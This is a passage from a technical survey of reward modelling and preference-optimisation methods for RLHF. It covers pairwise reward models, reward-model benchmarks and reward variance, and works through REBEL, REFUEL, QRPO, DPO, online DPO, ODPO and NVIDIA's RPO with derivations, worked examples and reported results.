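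*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the score with the probability that a response y beats a reference answer y* to the same prompt x. With an ordinary reward model, the new reward is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y*)). It always lies between 0 and 1, and adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it.

| Score of y minus score of y* | Probability of winning | Gain from one more point |
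|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Xu and colleagues argue that the flattening at the top of the curve stops training from pushing scores ever higher on prompts where the policy already beats the reference answer, and so reduces exploitation of the reward model's errors. The curve is equally flat at the bottom, so when the policy is far below the reference answer, a real improvement adds little to the reward.

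### Models that judge two responses together

A scalar reward model scores each response separately, while a pairwise judge takes both as input and can compare them point by point. The simplest pairwise judge is a general language model instructed to pick the better response. It can output a probability p that y1 is better, in which case log[p/(1 − p)] replaces Δr. Unlike a scalar model, a pairwise judge can produce cyclic preferences.

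Xu and colleagues at ByteDance trained such a judge for their framework, Pairwise-RL. The judge reads a question and two responses, then answers yes or no to whether one response is better than the other. They trained it on 261,760 human comparisons. To counter its tendency to favor a response because of its position, they put both orders of each pair in the same batch and added a small penalty for inconsistent answers.

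During policy training, the judge compares the policy's response with another response in both orders, and the reward is the average of the two probabilities it gives that the policy's response is better. If that probability is 0.70 when the policy's response comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, the reward is 0.65. If the two responses are identical, the reward is exactly 0.5, because averaging cancels any bias toward one position.

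The judge matched human choices in 69.5% of pairs from ByteDance's own data, compared with 65.8% for a scalar model. On prompts from outside that distribution, the judge matched 74.4% and the scalar model 70.9%. On an easier public benchmark, they performed about the same.

Scoring against a reference answer y* introduces a prompt-level shift of its own, because the quality of y* varies from prompt to prompt. An average response earns a higher reward when the reference is poor than when it is good. Two of Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Including the reference answer in the value network's input raised the policy's reasoning score from 36.8 to 39.5. Using the worst of five samples as the reference, instead of one random sample, raised the policy's overall score from 39.2 to 40.1, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the more consistent quality of the worst-of-five answers.

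The overall score rose to 41.7 when the references were the best of 30 samples, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50. Xu and colleagues suspect that the scalar model that picked the references had begun to choose answers it overrated. The drop is small, and they give no error bars.

On a 70-billion-parameter model, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 on ByteDance's internal tests, against 50.9 for ordinary PPO. It gained three to four points on two public reasoning benchmarks and lost 1.5 on a coding one. The framework changes the judge, the reference answer and the form of the reward at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped. The penalty had almost no effect because β was only 0.001. At that strength, a gap of 0.23 in win probability would allow an h of 230.

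### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually measure a reward model by how often it ranks two responses correctly. Noise in the labels limits this figure. If labellers preferred the better response 73% of the time in every pair, even a perfect model would match only 73% of their choices, so Xu and colleagues' figures of around 70% on human choices are better than they look.

Benchmarks reduce the noise by using pairs with a clear right answer. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), gives each prompt one chosen and one rejected response, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik and colleagues, is harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

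Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, had the highest average in the 2025 results, at 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising answers that stay on topic and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". These figures understate accuracy on a single pair, because the correct response has to win three comparisons. If the three were independent, 66.3% would correspond to about 87% per pair. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, had a lower average of 79.5% but scored 89.8% on mathematics.

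One part of the benchmark tests how far apart the scores are, as well as their order. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should score them about equally. Malik and colleagues check whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If it isn't, training may do more to replace "green" with "red" than to remove wrong answers.

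A reward model that does well on a benchmark may do less well in training, because the benchmark's responses come from a fixed set of models while the policy keeps producing new text. Pan and colleagues point out that the reward model must extrapolate further as the policy moves away from the training data, and that small changes in wording can alter a score considerably.

### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

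*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues, by contrast, found that scores on their newer benchmark correlated strongly with results when the reward model only picked the best of several responses, and were a helpful signal for PPO training. But a reward model built from a different model family than the policy could give much worse results, regardless of its score.

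Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a partial explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy-gradient update also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over responses that the policy itself produces for a prompt. For two independent samples, it equals

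½ E[(Δr)²]

so anyone who trains on pairs can estimate it from the scores already collected.

The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount provably grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward model's scores to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. This holds for increases in the true reward as well as in the reward model's scores. Multiplying all scores by c multiplies the variance by c², so the variances of different reward models can be meaningfully compared only after their scores are normalised.

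The paper's second theorem shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model's accuracy can be as low as 2/n, where n is the number of possible responses. This happens when it correctly ranks one excellent response above all the others but reverses every other pair. With 100 responses, its accuracy is 2%, but a large gap between the top score and the rest still moves the policy towards the excellent response. A perfectly accurate model barely moves the policy if the gaps between its scores are tiny.

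The variance also depends on the policy. If A and B are the only responses and Δr = 1, the variance is 0.25 for a policy that gives each half the time and about 0.001 for one that gives A once in a thousand draws, even though the reward model is the same. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy cannot capture this dependence. The dependence may be one reason the model family mattered in Malik and colleagues' experiments, although they did not attribute the effect to variance.

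The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the second theorem also assumes a policy with a separate parameter for every response. Razin and colleagues' experiments, on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, agreed with the theory. In some cases, training on a learned reward model with a higher variance gave a better policy than training on the true reward. But when the scores are wrong, a high variance moves the policy quickly towards responses that the reward model overrates.

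## Squared loss: fitting the policy to the reward difference

For each pair of responses, the objective implies a specific value of h, the amount by which training should shift the policy towards y1 over y2. A squared loss turns this into a regression problem, where training reduces the squared error between the prediction βh and the target Δr, the reward difference.

### From the objective to the loss

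Written out, the objective's exact solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of the numerator over all responses. Solved for the reward, this becomes

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

To check that π* is the optimum, substitute the right-hand side for r in the objective. This cancels π_ref and leaves

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

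Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

For a pair, Z(x) cancels and the optimal policy has Δr = βh. A policy in training will not satisfy this exactly, so the loss penalises the error:

loss = (βh − Δr)²

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both h and Δr, so the loss is the same whichever response comes first and the pairs don't need labels for which response won.

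If the loss is zero on every possible pair, then β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] differs from r(x, y) by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Because probabilities sum to one, that amount must be β log Z(x), and the policy is π*. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any positive β and any finite reward, assuming that the reference gives every response nonzero probability and that the training distribution includes every pair.

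A real dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so Song and colleagues' three-response counterexample for DPO also applies to the squared loss. The policy that gives an unseen third response a probability of 0.095 has zero loss, because h and Δr are both 0 on the only pair in the data.

### Why one response is not enough

With a single response, the corresponding loss is

(r(x, y) − β log Z(x) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²

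and Z(x) stays in it. Suppose that A and B are the only possible responses and the reference gives each half the time. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5 and β = 0.1, β log Z(x) is 1.43. The correct log-ratios are then 0.69 for A, which doubles its probability to almost 1, and −9.31 for B. Leaving out Z(x) would change these targets to 15 and 5. The policy cannot reach either one, because no probability can exceed 1, and the loss would push up the vague answer as well as the good one.

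Sampling does not give a usable estimate of Z(x) either. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and when β is small, that average depends mostly on rare, high-scoring responses. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that about 10⁴⁰ samples would be needed if scores followed a standard normal distribution and β were 0.1. In that case, most of the average comes from responses about 10 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one response in 10²³ scores that high. Real scores may have a shorter tail, in which case fewer samples would be needed.

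Some methods treat Z(x) as a constant. DRO trains a second network alongside the policy to predict it, which brings back much of the complexity of PPO's critic. Using a pair instead requires one more response and one more score.

### What the loss does to the worked example

Differentiating the loss and moving downhill gives a gradient weight of

2β(Δr − βh)

The table below shows how training proceeds on a pair of responses, A and B, with Δr = 1 and β = 0.1. The last column assumes that the reference model generates each response half the time.

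| h | Loss | Gradient weight | Odds of A over B multiplied by | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 148 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 22,026 | 0.99995 |
| 15 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 3.3 million | 0.9999997 |

The weight falls linearly to zero at the target and then changes sign, so the loss pulls the policy back if it overshoots. Halfway to the target, the policy already gives A 99.3% of the time. Going the rest of the way only reduces B from 0.7% to 0.005%.

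A small β strongly amplifies the scores and any errors in them. A reward difference of 1 means that labellers prefer A by odds of 2.7 to 1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by the same 2.7 when β = 1, but by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. If the reward model overestimates Δr by 0.2, the target for h is too high by 2 at β = 0.1, which is a factor of 7 in the odds. At β = 0.01, the target is too high by 20, which is a factor of almost 500 million.

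When β is very small, training usually stops long before h reaches its target, so βh remains negligible and the weight stays close to 2βΔr. The loss then pushes each pair in proportion to its reward difference, and because this push hardly weakens during training, the learning rate and the number of steps determine the final policy. Matrenok and colleagues obtained most of their best models with weak penalties, but they warn that such settings would not be stable in a large pipeline that trains for many tasks. They note that Meta trained the Llama 3 models with DPO at β = 0.1.

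### REBEL

REBEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, applies the squared loss in rounds. Starting from a policy π_0, round t has four steps.

1. Draw a batch of prompts. For each one, sample y1 from the current policy π_t and y2 from the base distribution, which can also be π_t.
2. Score both responses and compute Δr.
3. Adjust the policy to minimise the sum of (h_t/η − Δr)² over the batch, where h_t is the log-ratio difference measured against π_t.
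4. Call the result π_(t+1) and start the next round with it.

The constant 1/η replaces the earlier β. For Reddit summaries, Gao and colleagues used η = 1 and batches of 512 prompts, with four passes over each batch. One run through the 117,000 training prompts took about 230 rounds.

At the start of each round, the policy and its reference are identical, so h_t is zero and the gradient weight is 2Δr/η. With only one update per batch, this would be an ordinary policy-gradient update weighted by the reward difference. The squared loss makes a difference only from the second update on the same batch, when it reduces the weight of pairs whose h_t has already moved toward Δr/η.

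### What repeated rounds optimise

With a fixed reference, fitting the same pairs again changes nothing once h has reached its target. With REBEL, every round sets a new target on top of the last one. If each round solves its regression exactly, the policy after T rounds is proportional to

π_0(y|x) exp(ηT × r(x, y))

which is the optimum for a fixed reference with β = 1/(ηT). The effective penalty therefore weakens with every round. In the long run, the method maximises the reward alone, and η controls only how fast the policy moves.

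To keep the policy near its starting point, Gao and colleagues subtract a second penalty from the reward, so that a response earns its score minus γ log[π_t(y|x)/π_0(y|x)]. Let h_0 be the log-ratio difference measured against the starting policy. An exact round then changes it to

(1 − ηγ)h_0 + ηΔr

which, for a small enough η, settles at Δr/γ. That is the optimum of the original objective with β = γ. In the worked example, with η = 1, the two versions develop like this:

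| Rounds | h_0 without the second penalty | h_0 with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 9.9 |
| No limit | Keeps growing | 10 |

Gao and colleagues set γ to 0.05 for the summaries. With γ at zero, a reward difference of 1 would have produced an h_0 of 230 after 230 exact rounds. They set γ to zero for the three rounds with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

They could have used the starting policy as the reference in every round, as Mao and colleagues did in a method from the same year. They object that this makes steady improvement hard to prove, because the policy can change sharply between rounds while staying the same distance from the starting policy. This objection applies only to imperfect fits, since a perfect fit to a fixed reference would reach the optimum in one round and stay there.

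### Mirror descent and the natural policy gradient

An exact round of REBEL is a step of mirror descent, a standard optimisation method that improves the objective while penalising distance from the current point. When the point is a probability distribution and the distance is the KL divergence, the step multiplies each probability by exp(η × reward) and rescales. It follows from known theory that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T, that bounded rewards limit how far the policy moves in one round, and that no round lowers the expected reward. The last result holds because, as η grows from zero, the expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the policy, which is never negative. Razin and colleagues linked this same variance to the speed of policy-gradient training.

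A language model's response probabilities all depend on shared parameters, so training cannot set each one separately. The natural policy gradient, an older method for this situation, measures the size of a step by how much the policy's output changes rather than how much the parameters change.

The connection with REBEL is clearest for a policy with a single parameter. If g is the rate at which h changes with the parameter, an ordinary gradient step moves the parameter in proportion to gΔr, so h changes in proportion to g²Δr. Doubling g therefore quadruples the change in h. If we replace h_t in REBEL's loss with its linear approximation, g times the change in the parameter, the loss is zero when the parameter changes by ηΔr/g. The change in h is then ηΔr, whatever the value of g.

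With many parameters, dividing by g² becomes multiplying by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of ∇log π(y|x) times its own transpose. Gao and colleagues prove that solving the linearised regression in one Gauss-Newton step gives exactly the natural policy gradient. The solution uses each response's score minus the other's, which acts as a baseline and reduces noise.

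For a model with a billion parameters, the Fisher matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries. REBEL never computes it, because ordinary gradient steps on the squared loss approach the same kind of solution without it. How close they get depends on how long training continues on each batch, and four passes may leave the policy far from that solution.

### The regret bound

The mirror-descent guarantees assume a perfect fit on every possible pair. Gao and colleagues also prove a bound that needs only a good fit on average. Take any comparison policy, for example the best one that the samples cover. After T rounds, at least one of REBEL's policies has an expected reward that falls short of the comparison policy's by no more than

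2A√(ln N / T) + √(10Cε)

Here N is the number of possible responses, A is the largest advantage in absolute value, ε is an upper bound on the regression's average squared error in every round, and C is the coverage of the comparison policy by the base distribution. The first term accounts for the time it takes to move the policy, and the second accounts for errors in the fit.

The proof assumes that training starts from a policy that gives all responses equal probability and that η is set to a particular value depending on T. It also assumes that at least one response in each pair comes from the current policy. If both came from elsewhere, the bound would include another coverage ratio.

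In practice the constants are large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and summaries of 53 tokens, ln N is about 573. If A = 1, the first term falls to 0.1 only after about 229,000 rounds. After 230 rounds it is 3.2, which guarantees nothing, since no advantage exceeds 1. A pretrained model is a much better start than a uniform one. The proof uses the uniform start only to cap the comparison policy's divergence from the starting policy, so a divergence of 30 nats could replace the 573, but reaching 0.1 would still take 12,000 rounds. With C = 100, keeping the second term below 0.1 requires a typical error of no more than 0.003 in the reward difference.

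Gao and colleagues argue that ε should be small because language models are flexible enough to fit the reward difference. That is plausible for the summaries, where η was 1. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they set η to a million in the first round and used the raw scores of a reward model called ArmoRM. In Matrenok and colleagues' experiments, average ArmoRM scores on one dataset rose only from about 0.15 to 0.20 over training. A difference of 0.05 would give h_t a target of 50,000, or 250 nats per token for 200-token responses. The policy almost certainly fell far short of this, so the error was about as large as the differences themselves. Yet that round more than doubled the model's AlpacaEval win rate, which the theory of exact regression does little to explain. The loss was probably just pushing the policy in proportion to Δr.

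### Reward distillation with a fixed reference

Fisch and colleagues independently arrived at the same squared error, which they call a distillation loss because it transfers the reward model's judgements into the policy. They keep the starting policy as the reference throughout and train on a fixed set of pairs, so they do not need to generate new responses. The reward model scores every pair once before training, so it does not have to be in memory during training. It can also be much larger than the policy.

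Because β and the reference never change, repeated passes over the data keep the same target, so the policy does not drift towards pure reward maximisation as REBEL's can. However, it never generates the responses whose probabilities it has got wrong, and it is guaranteed to reach π* only if the data include every pair.

The distillation loss reduces to IPO when the preferred response has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. Δr is then 1 for every labelled pair, so the target for h is 1/β whether the preferred response is slightly or much better. When several people label the same pair, disagreement lowers the average target. If 73% of labels favour A, the average target for βh is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, which gives h = 4.6 at β = 0.1. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so this averaging rarely happens. A reward model supplies a graded target without repeated labels because it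 has learned from many similar pairs. It might give a near-tie a reward difference of 0.1, which lowers the target to h = 1 at the same β.

In Fisch and colleagues' experiments, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data was unbiased. It did better than DPO and IPO when they biased the data towards longer or shorter summaries, particularly in a pessimistic version that allows for errors in the reward model.

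### Conversations with several turns

In a conversation, a reply can be good because of what it leads to. A clarifying question, for example, may add nothing at first but make the final answer much better. The simplest way to train on conversations is to treat all earlier turns as a long prompt and compare two versions of the last reply, but then the policy never learns to ask the question. The policy also trains on histories that another model produced, although in use it continues from its own earlier replies.

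*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) extends REBEL to multi-turn conversations with a method called REFUEL. The method runs a conversation between the current policy and a user up to a random turn, then samples two replies. The conversation continues separately from each reply to the end, with the current policy still answering the user. A reward model scores the two complete conversations, and the squared loss fits the difference between the two replies' log-ratios to the difference between those scores. The later turns affect the scores, but the loss does not directly change their probabilities.

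Replies should be compared by their Q-values. A reply's Q-value is the expected final score if the policy gives that reply and then carries on as usual. A single continuation gives a noisy estimate of it. Suppose one reply has a Q-value 1 higher than the other, and chance events later in the conversation add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each final score. The better reply then leads to the lower final score in 36% of pairs. A squared loss still works because the average of the targets minimizes it, and the average difference is still 1. Since the same two replies rarely occur twice, the averaging has to happen across similar pairs, so noisy conversations need more data.

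The regret bound has the same form as REBEL's, but both terms grow with the number of turns. It also depends on the product of two kinds of coverage, one for the conversation so far and one for the next reply. If a comparison policy is twice as likely as the current policy to give each of five replies, the ratio is 16 for the history before the fifth reply and 2 for the reply itself, so the product is 32.

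In another respect, the theory makes a weaker assumption than the standard analysis of the natural policy gradient. A Q-value depends partly on how well the conversation has gone so far, which may be very hard to predict, and partly on the reply. Taking the difference between two replies' Q-values removes the first part. If two replies to an easy user have Q-values of 10.5 and 10, and two replies to a difficult user have 1.5 and 1, the policy only has to represent a difference of 0.5 in both cases. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, up to rescaling, Gao, Zhan and colleagues prove that this assumption is strictly weaker than the usual one. They give a case in which REFUEL's error can be zero while a linear fit to the Q-values has a squared error of 1.

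To test the method, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations of up to five turns, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 playing the user. GPT-4 compared the results with the original model's replies on 500 test prompts. Four versions of training with the squared loss separate the effect of the histories from the effect of training on every turn. These are the win rates averaged over the five turns:

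| Source of the earlier turns | Training on the last turn only | Training on every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Current policy and simulated user | 54.2% | 56.3% (REFUEL, first round) |

Each change added two to three points. REFUEL's advantage over the simplest version came in the later turns. It scored 54.6% on the first turn, below the simplest version's 60.0%, but by the fifth turn it led 59.4% to 48.4%.

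REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model also beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 by 3 to 4 points on the fourth and fifth turns. With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so that lead could be due to chance. The larger model had the higher average win rate, at 61.2%. A single model played the user in both training and testing, and real users may behave differently.

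In a second test, the user's questions came from the dataset and did not depend on the replies. REFUEL again did best, winning 79.6% of comparisons, against 73.4% for training on the last turn after the policy's own replies. Training on every turn with histories from the dataset reached only 34.4%, so the gains in the first test do not add up in every setting.

### Making one response enough

Later work has returned to the single-response loss. Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), by Matrenok and colleagues, avoids the problem of estimating Z(x) by changing the reward. It replaces a response's score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If the scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model. The partition function is then the same for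 every prompt:

Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so the target for a response's log-ratio is (quantile − 0.77)/0.1. Responses in the top 23% become more probable and the rest become less probable, and the best response's probability rises by at most a factor of 10. Suppose that scores for the question about the sky are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Response A is at quantile 0.93 and has a target of 1.63, while B is at 0.69 and has a target of −0.78. The implied h is the difference, 2.4, compared with 10 for the raw scores. The change QRPO targets is therefore much smaller at the same β. QRPO's optimal policy resembles picking the best of 1/β + 1 samples, which is 11 here.

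Matrenok and colleagues argue that training on pairs discards useful information. If both responses are better than what the policy usually writes, a pairwise loss still pushes the probability of one up and the other down. It also sets a target only for the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can reach that target while both probabilities fall and text outside the data becomes more probable. A single-response loss gives each response its own target, which rules this out for the responses in the data.

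QRPO still depends on comparisons, because it needs scored reference responses to every prompt to estimate the quantile. The quantile depends only on rank, not on how far apart the scores are. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. With three, the estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Using more reference responses improved the results when the training responses came from the reference policy. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses were enough, since most of the training responses ranked near the top.

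They trained 225 models with each of four methods, using two starting models and two chat datasets. In all four combinations of starting model and dataset, QRPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 4 to 10 points above REBEL's and at least as high as DPO's. On programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, the average pass rate was 32.7% for QRPO, 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL.

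REBEL did no better than DPO in most of these comparisons, although it used the size of each reward difference and DPO did not. Gao and colleagues had found a small advantage for REBEL when both methods trained on the same pairs. Matrenok and colleagues ran REBEL for a single round with a fixed reference, which makes it effectively the same as the distillation loss, so their result is not evidence against REBEL with fresh samples in every round. They did find that policies trained with QRPO or REBEL on ArmoRM's scores had much less length bias than policies trained on win-or-lose labels derived from the same scores. ArmoRM's training had included a correction for its preference for long answers.

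## Logistic losses: DPO, and DPO with labels from a reward model

A squared loss needs a numerical target for every pair, so a reward model has to score both responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same relation, Δr = βh for the optimal policy, but needs only a record of which response a labeller preferred. It trains the policy with the loss normally used to train a reward model.

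### Deriving the loss

The Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both rewards with the expression that follows from the objective's closed-form optimum, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Z(x) terms cancel. If y1 is the preferred response, this leaves

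−log σ(βh)

This loss trains only the policy. Minimising it fits the policy's implicit reward to the labellers' choices, just as ordinary reward-model training fits an explicit score to them.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that a policy's implicit reward can express the same preferences as any free-standing reward function, even though the policy's probabilities must sum to one. Subtracting β log Z(x) from a reward function gives the implicit reward of that function's optimal policy. The subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, so the predicted preferences stay the same.

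### What DPO removes and what it keeps

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs. It needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training, so only the policy and the reference model must be in memory. The reference model never changes, so all its log-probabilities can be computed in one pass over the pairs before training.

The objective is still reward minus β times the KL divergence. DPO reaches the same optimum as exact optimisation of the true reward if labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the pairs cover every response that the reference model can produce, and training finds the exact minimum with unlimited data. DPO can miss this optimum when the pairs leave out a response, as in Song and colleagues' counterexample.

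Stopping before the loss reaches its minimum also matters. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that DPO enforces the KL penalty only at the optimum, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward throughout training. Wu and colleagues suspect that this kind of difference explains why DPO often moves further from the reference than PPO. Each DPO step brings the policy closer to the final target by DPO's own measure, but the intermediate policies aren't guaranteed to offer a good trade-off between reward and divergence.

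The derivation also assumes that the reference is the model that wrote the responses. Public datasets often contain responses from a model the user does not have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the model that wrote the responses.

### One label per pair

The gradient weight of the DPO loss is

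βσ(−βh)

The factor σ(−βh) is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response wins. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore get more weight than pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this factor could make the model's text degenerate.

In the worked example, with A preferred and β = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.05. It is still 0.027 at h = 10, where the squared loss has a weight of zero, and it stays positive however large h becomes.

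When a pair is labelled repeatedly, the choices of B push h back down, as they do for Δr in reward-model training. If 73% of labellers choose A, the upward and downward pushes cancel at h = 10, which is also the squared loss's target.

With only one label per pair, increasing h always lowers the loss. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the policy minimising the loss in this case does not depend on the reference, whatever the value of β. The paper attributes the reference's influence in practice to other limits on training, such as early stopping. Similar pairs with opposite labels can also limit h, because the policy has to fit all of them with the same parameters.

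### Putting the reward model back

The DPO loss also works with a reward model, although DPO was designed to avoid one. In online DPO, the policy generates pairs of responses, and the reward model scores them. The higher-scoring response in each pair is treated as preferred. A DPO update on these pairs then changes the policy before it generates the next batch.

Wu and colleagues described the combination in 2023 and named it online-DPO. They used it as a comparison for P3O and put the newly generated pairs in a replay buffer for training. They drew each label at random instead of always choosing the higher-scoring response. The response y1 won with probability σ(Δr), as it would with a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model.

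In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Guo and colleagues sample two responses from the current model and use another language model to pick the better one, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). The pair can then be used with the DPO loss, the IPO loss or the hinge loss of a method called SLiC. In the hinge loss max(0, 1 − βh), the weight stays at β until βh reaches 1 and then drops to zero.

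A language model that only picks the better of two responses does not indicate how much better it is. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore ask the AI judge for a score instead. They found that the scores agreed with human judgements more often than direct choices did. Their method, which uses the scores to weight supervised fine-tuning, also outperformed Guo and colleagues' approach. However, the two methods differ in their loss as well as their feedback, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the scores.

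### What the binary label discards

Suppose one pair of responses has a reward difference of 0.1 and another has a difference of 5. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that labellers would prefer the higher-scoring response 52% of the time in the first pair and 99% of the time in the second. If the higher-scoring response is always labelled as preferred, both pairs start with a weight of 0.05 and neither has a finite target.

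Errors in the scores also matter most for near-ties. If the true difference is 0.1 and the reward model's error in the difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, 42% of the labels will favour the worse response. Each wrong label starts training with the same weight as a label from a pair with an obvious winner.

Sampling limits how far online DPO can separate a single pair. In the worked example, if the reference gives A and B equally often, only 1.3% of new pairs contain both responses once h reaches 5. Sampling does less to limit a small bias that affects many different pairs. If the reward model adds 0.1 to the score of the longer response, that response wins every pair of otherwise equal quality, and the policy keeps learning to write longer text.

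### Soft labels

Instead of drawing a random label, an implementation can average the loss over the two possible labels, since the reward model has already supplied their probabilities. Wu and colleagues make this change to reduce the variance of the loss. Written out, it becomes

−σ(Δr) log σ(βh) − σ(−Δr) log σ(−βh)

and the gradient weight becomes

β[σ(Δr) − σ(βh)]

In the worked example, σ(Δr) is 0.73 and the weight starts at 0.023. A random label gives the same weight on average, but each draw gives either 0.05 or −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.044. Averaging over the labels removes this noise, which is almost twice as large as the average weight, without generating or scoring more responses.

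This weight falls to zero at h = 10 and then becomes negative, so the soft label restores the target that the hard label removed. The soft label also addresses the problem Hu and colleagues describe with having one label per pair. It is never exactly 0 or 1, so the best policy again depends on the reference policy.

For the pair with a reward difference of 0.1, the soft label is 0.525, the initial weight is only 0.0025, and the target is h = 1. The small bias towards length would lead to the same limited target. The soft label still depends on accurate scores on the Bradley-Terry scale.

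### Adding an offset

DPO with an offset (ODPO) uses the size of the gap differently. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the winner-and-loser label but require the winner's implicit reward to be higher by a certain amount. The loss is

−log σ(βh − Δ)

where the offset Δ is α times an increasing function of the difference between the two scores. With α = 0, it is ordinary DPO.

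The derivation adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each implicit reward. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, so the preferred response has the higher noisy reward with probability σ(βh), as in the Bradley-Terry model. ODPO maximises the probability that its noisy reward is higher by more than Δ, which is σ(βh − Δ). Meta used the same form of margin to train the reward model for Llama 2.

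If the offset equals the reward difference of 1, the three versions have these gradient weights in the worked example:

| h | DPO, hard label | DPO, soft label | ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.011 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.012 | −0.015 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.001 | −0.026 | 0.002 |

ODPO's offset delays the decline in the weight, so training separates responses with a large score difference more strongly. For a near-tie, the offset is close to zero and the loss is almost the same as DPO's. Because the weight never reaches zero, the policy can still overlearn these small differences.

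Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and compared runs by reward and KL divergence from the starting model. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, ODPO produced every run on the Pareto front, meaning the runs that no other run beat on both measures. With 7,500 pairs, it produced 66% of them. When they trained models to avoid toxic text, ODPO's share of the front was 100% with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. For summarisation, they set the offset from people's quality ratings, and ODPO had a higher average win rate than DPO against human-written summaries.

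### Reward-aware preference optimisation

NVIDIA introduced reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which describes the training of a 340-billion-parameter language model. The team had noticed that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the preferred ones. DPO ignores this and keeps widening the gap, so the policy can unlearn good responses. RPO instead fits the implicit reward difference to the reward model's difference:

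loss = D[βh ‖ ηΔr]

D is a measure of distance, and η multiplies the rewards. In REBEL, η took the place of 1/β, but in RPO, η and β are separate settings.

For Nemotron-4, NVIDIA converted both differences to probabilities, p = σ(βh) and q = σ(ηΔr), and used the KL divergence between them:

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

With η = 1, the RPO loss equals Wu and colleagues' averaged online DPO loss minus a term that does not depend on the policy, so the two losses have the same gradient. In the worked example, the RPO loss starts at 0.11 and falls to zero at h = 10, while the averaged loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.58.

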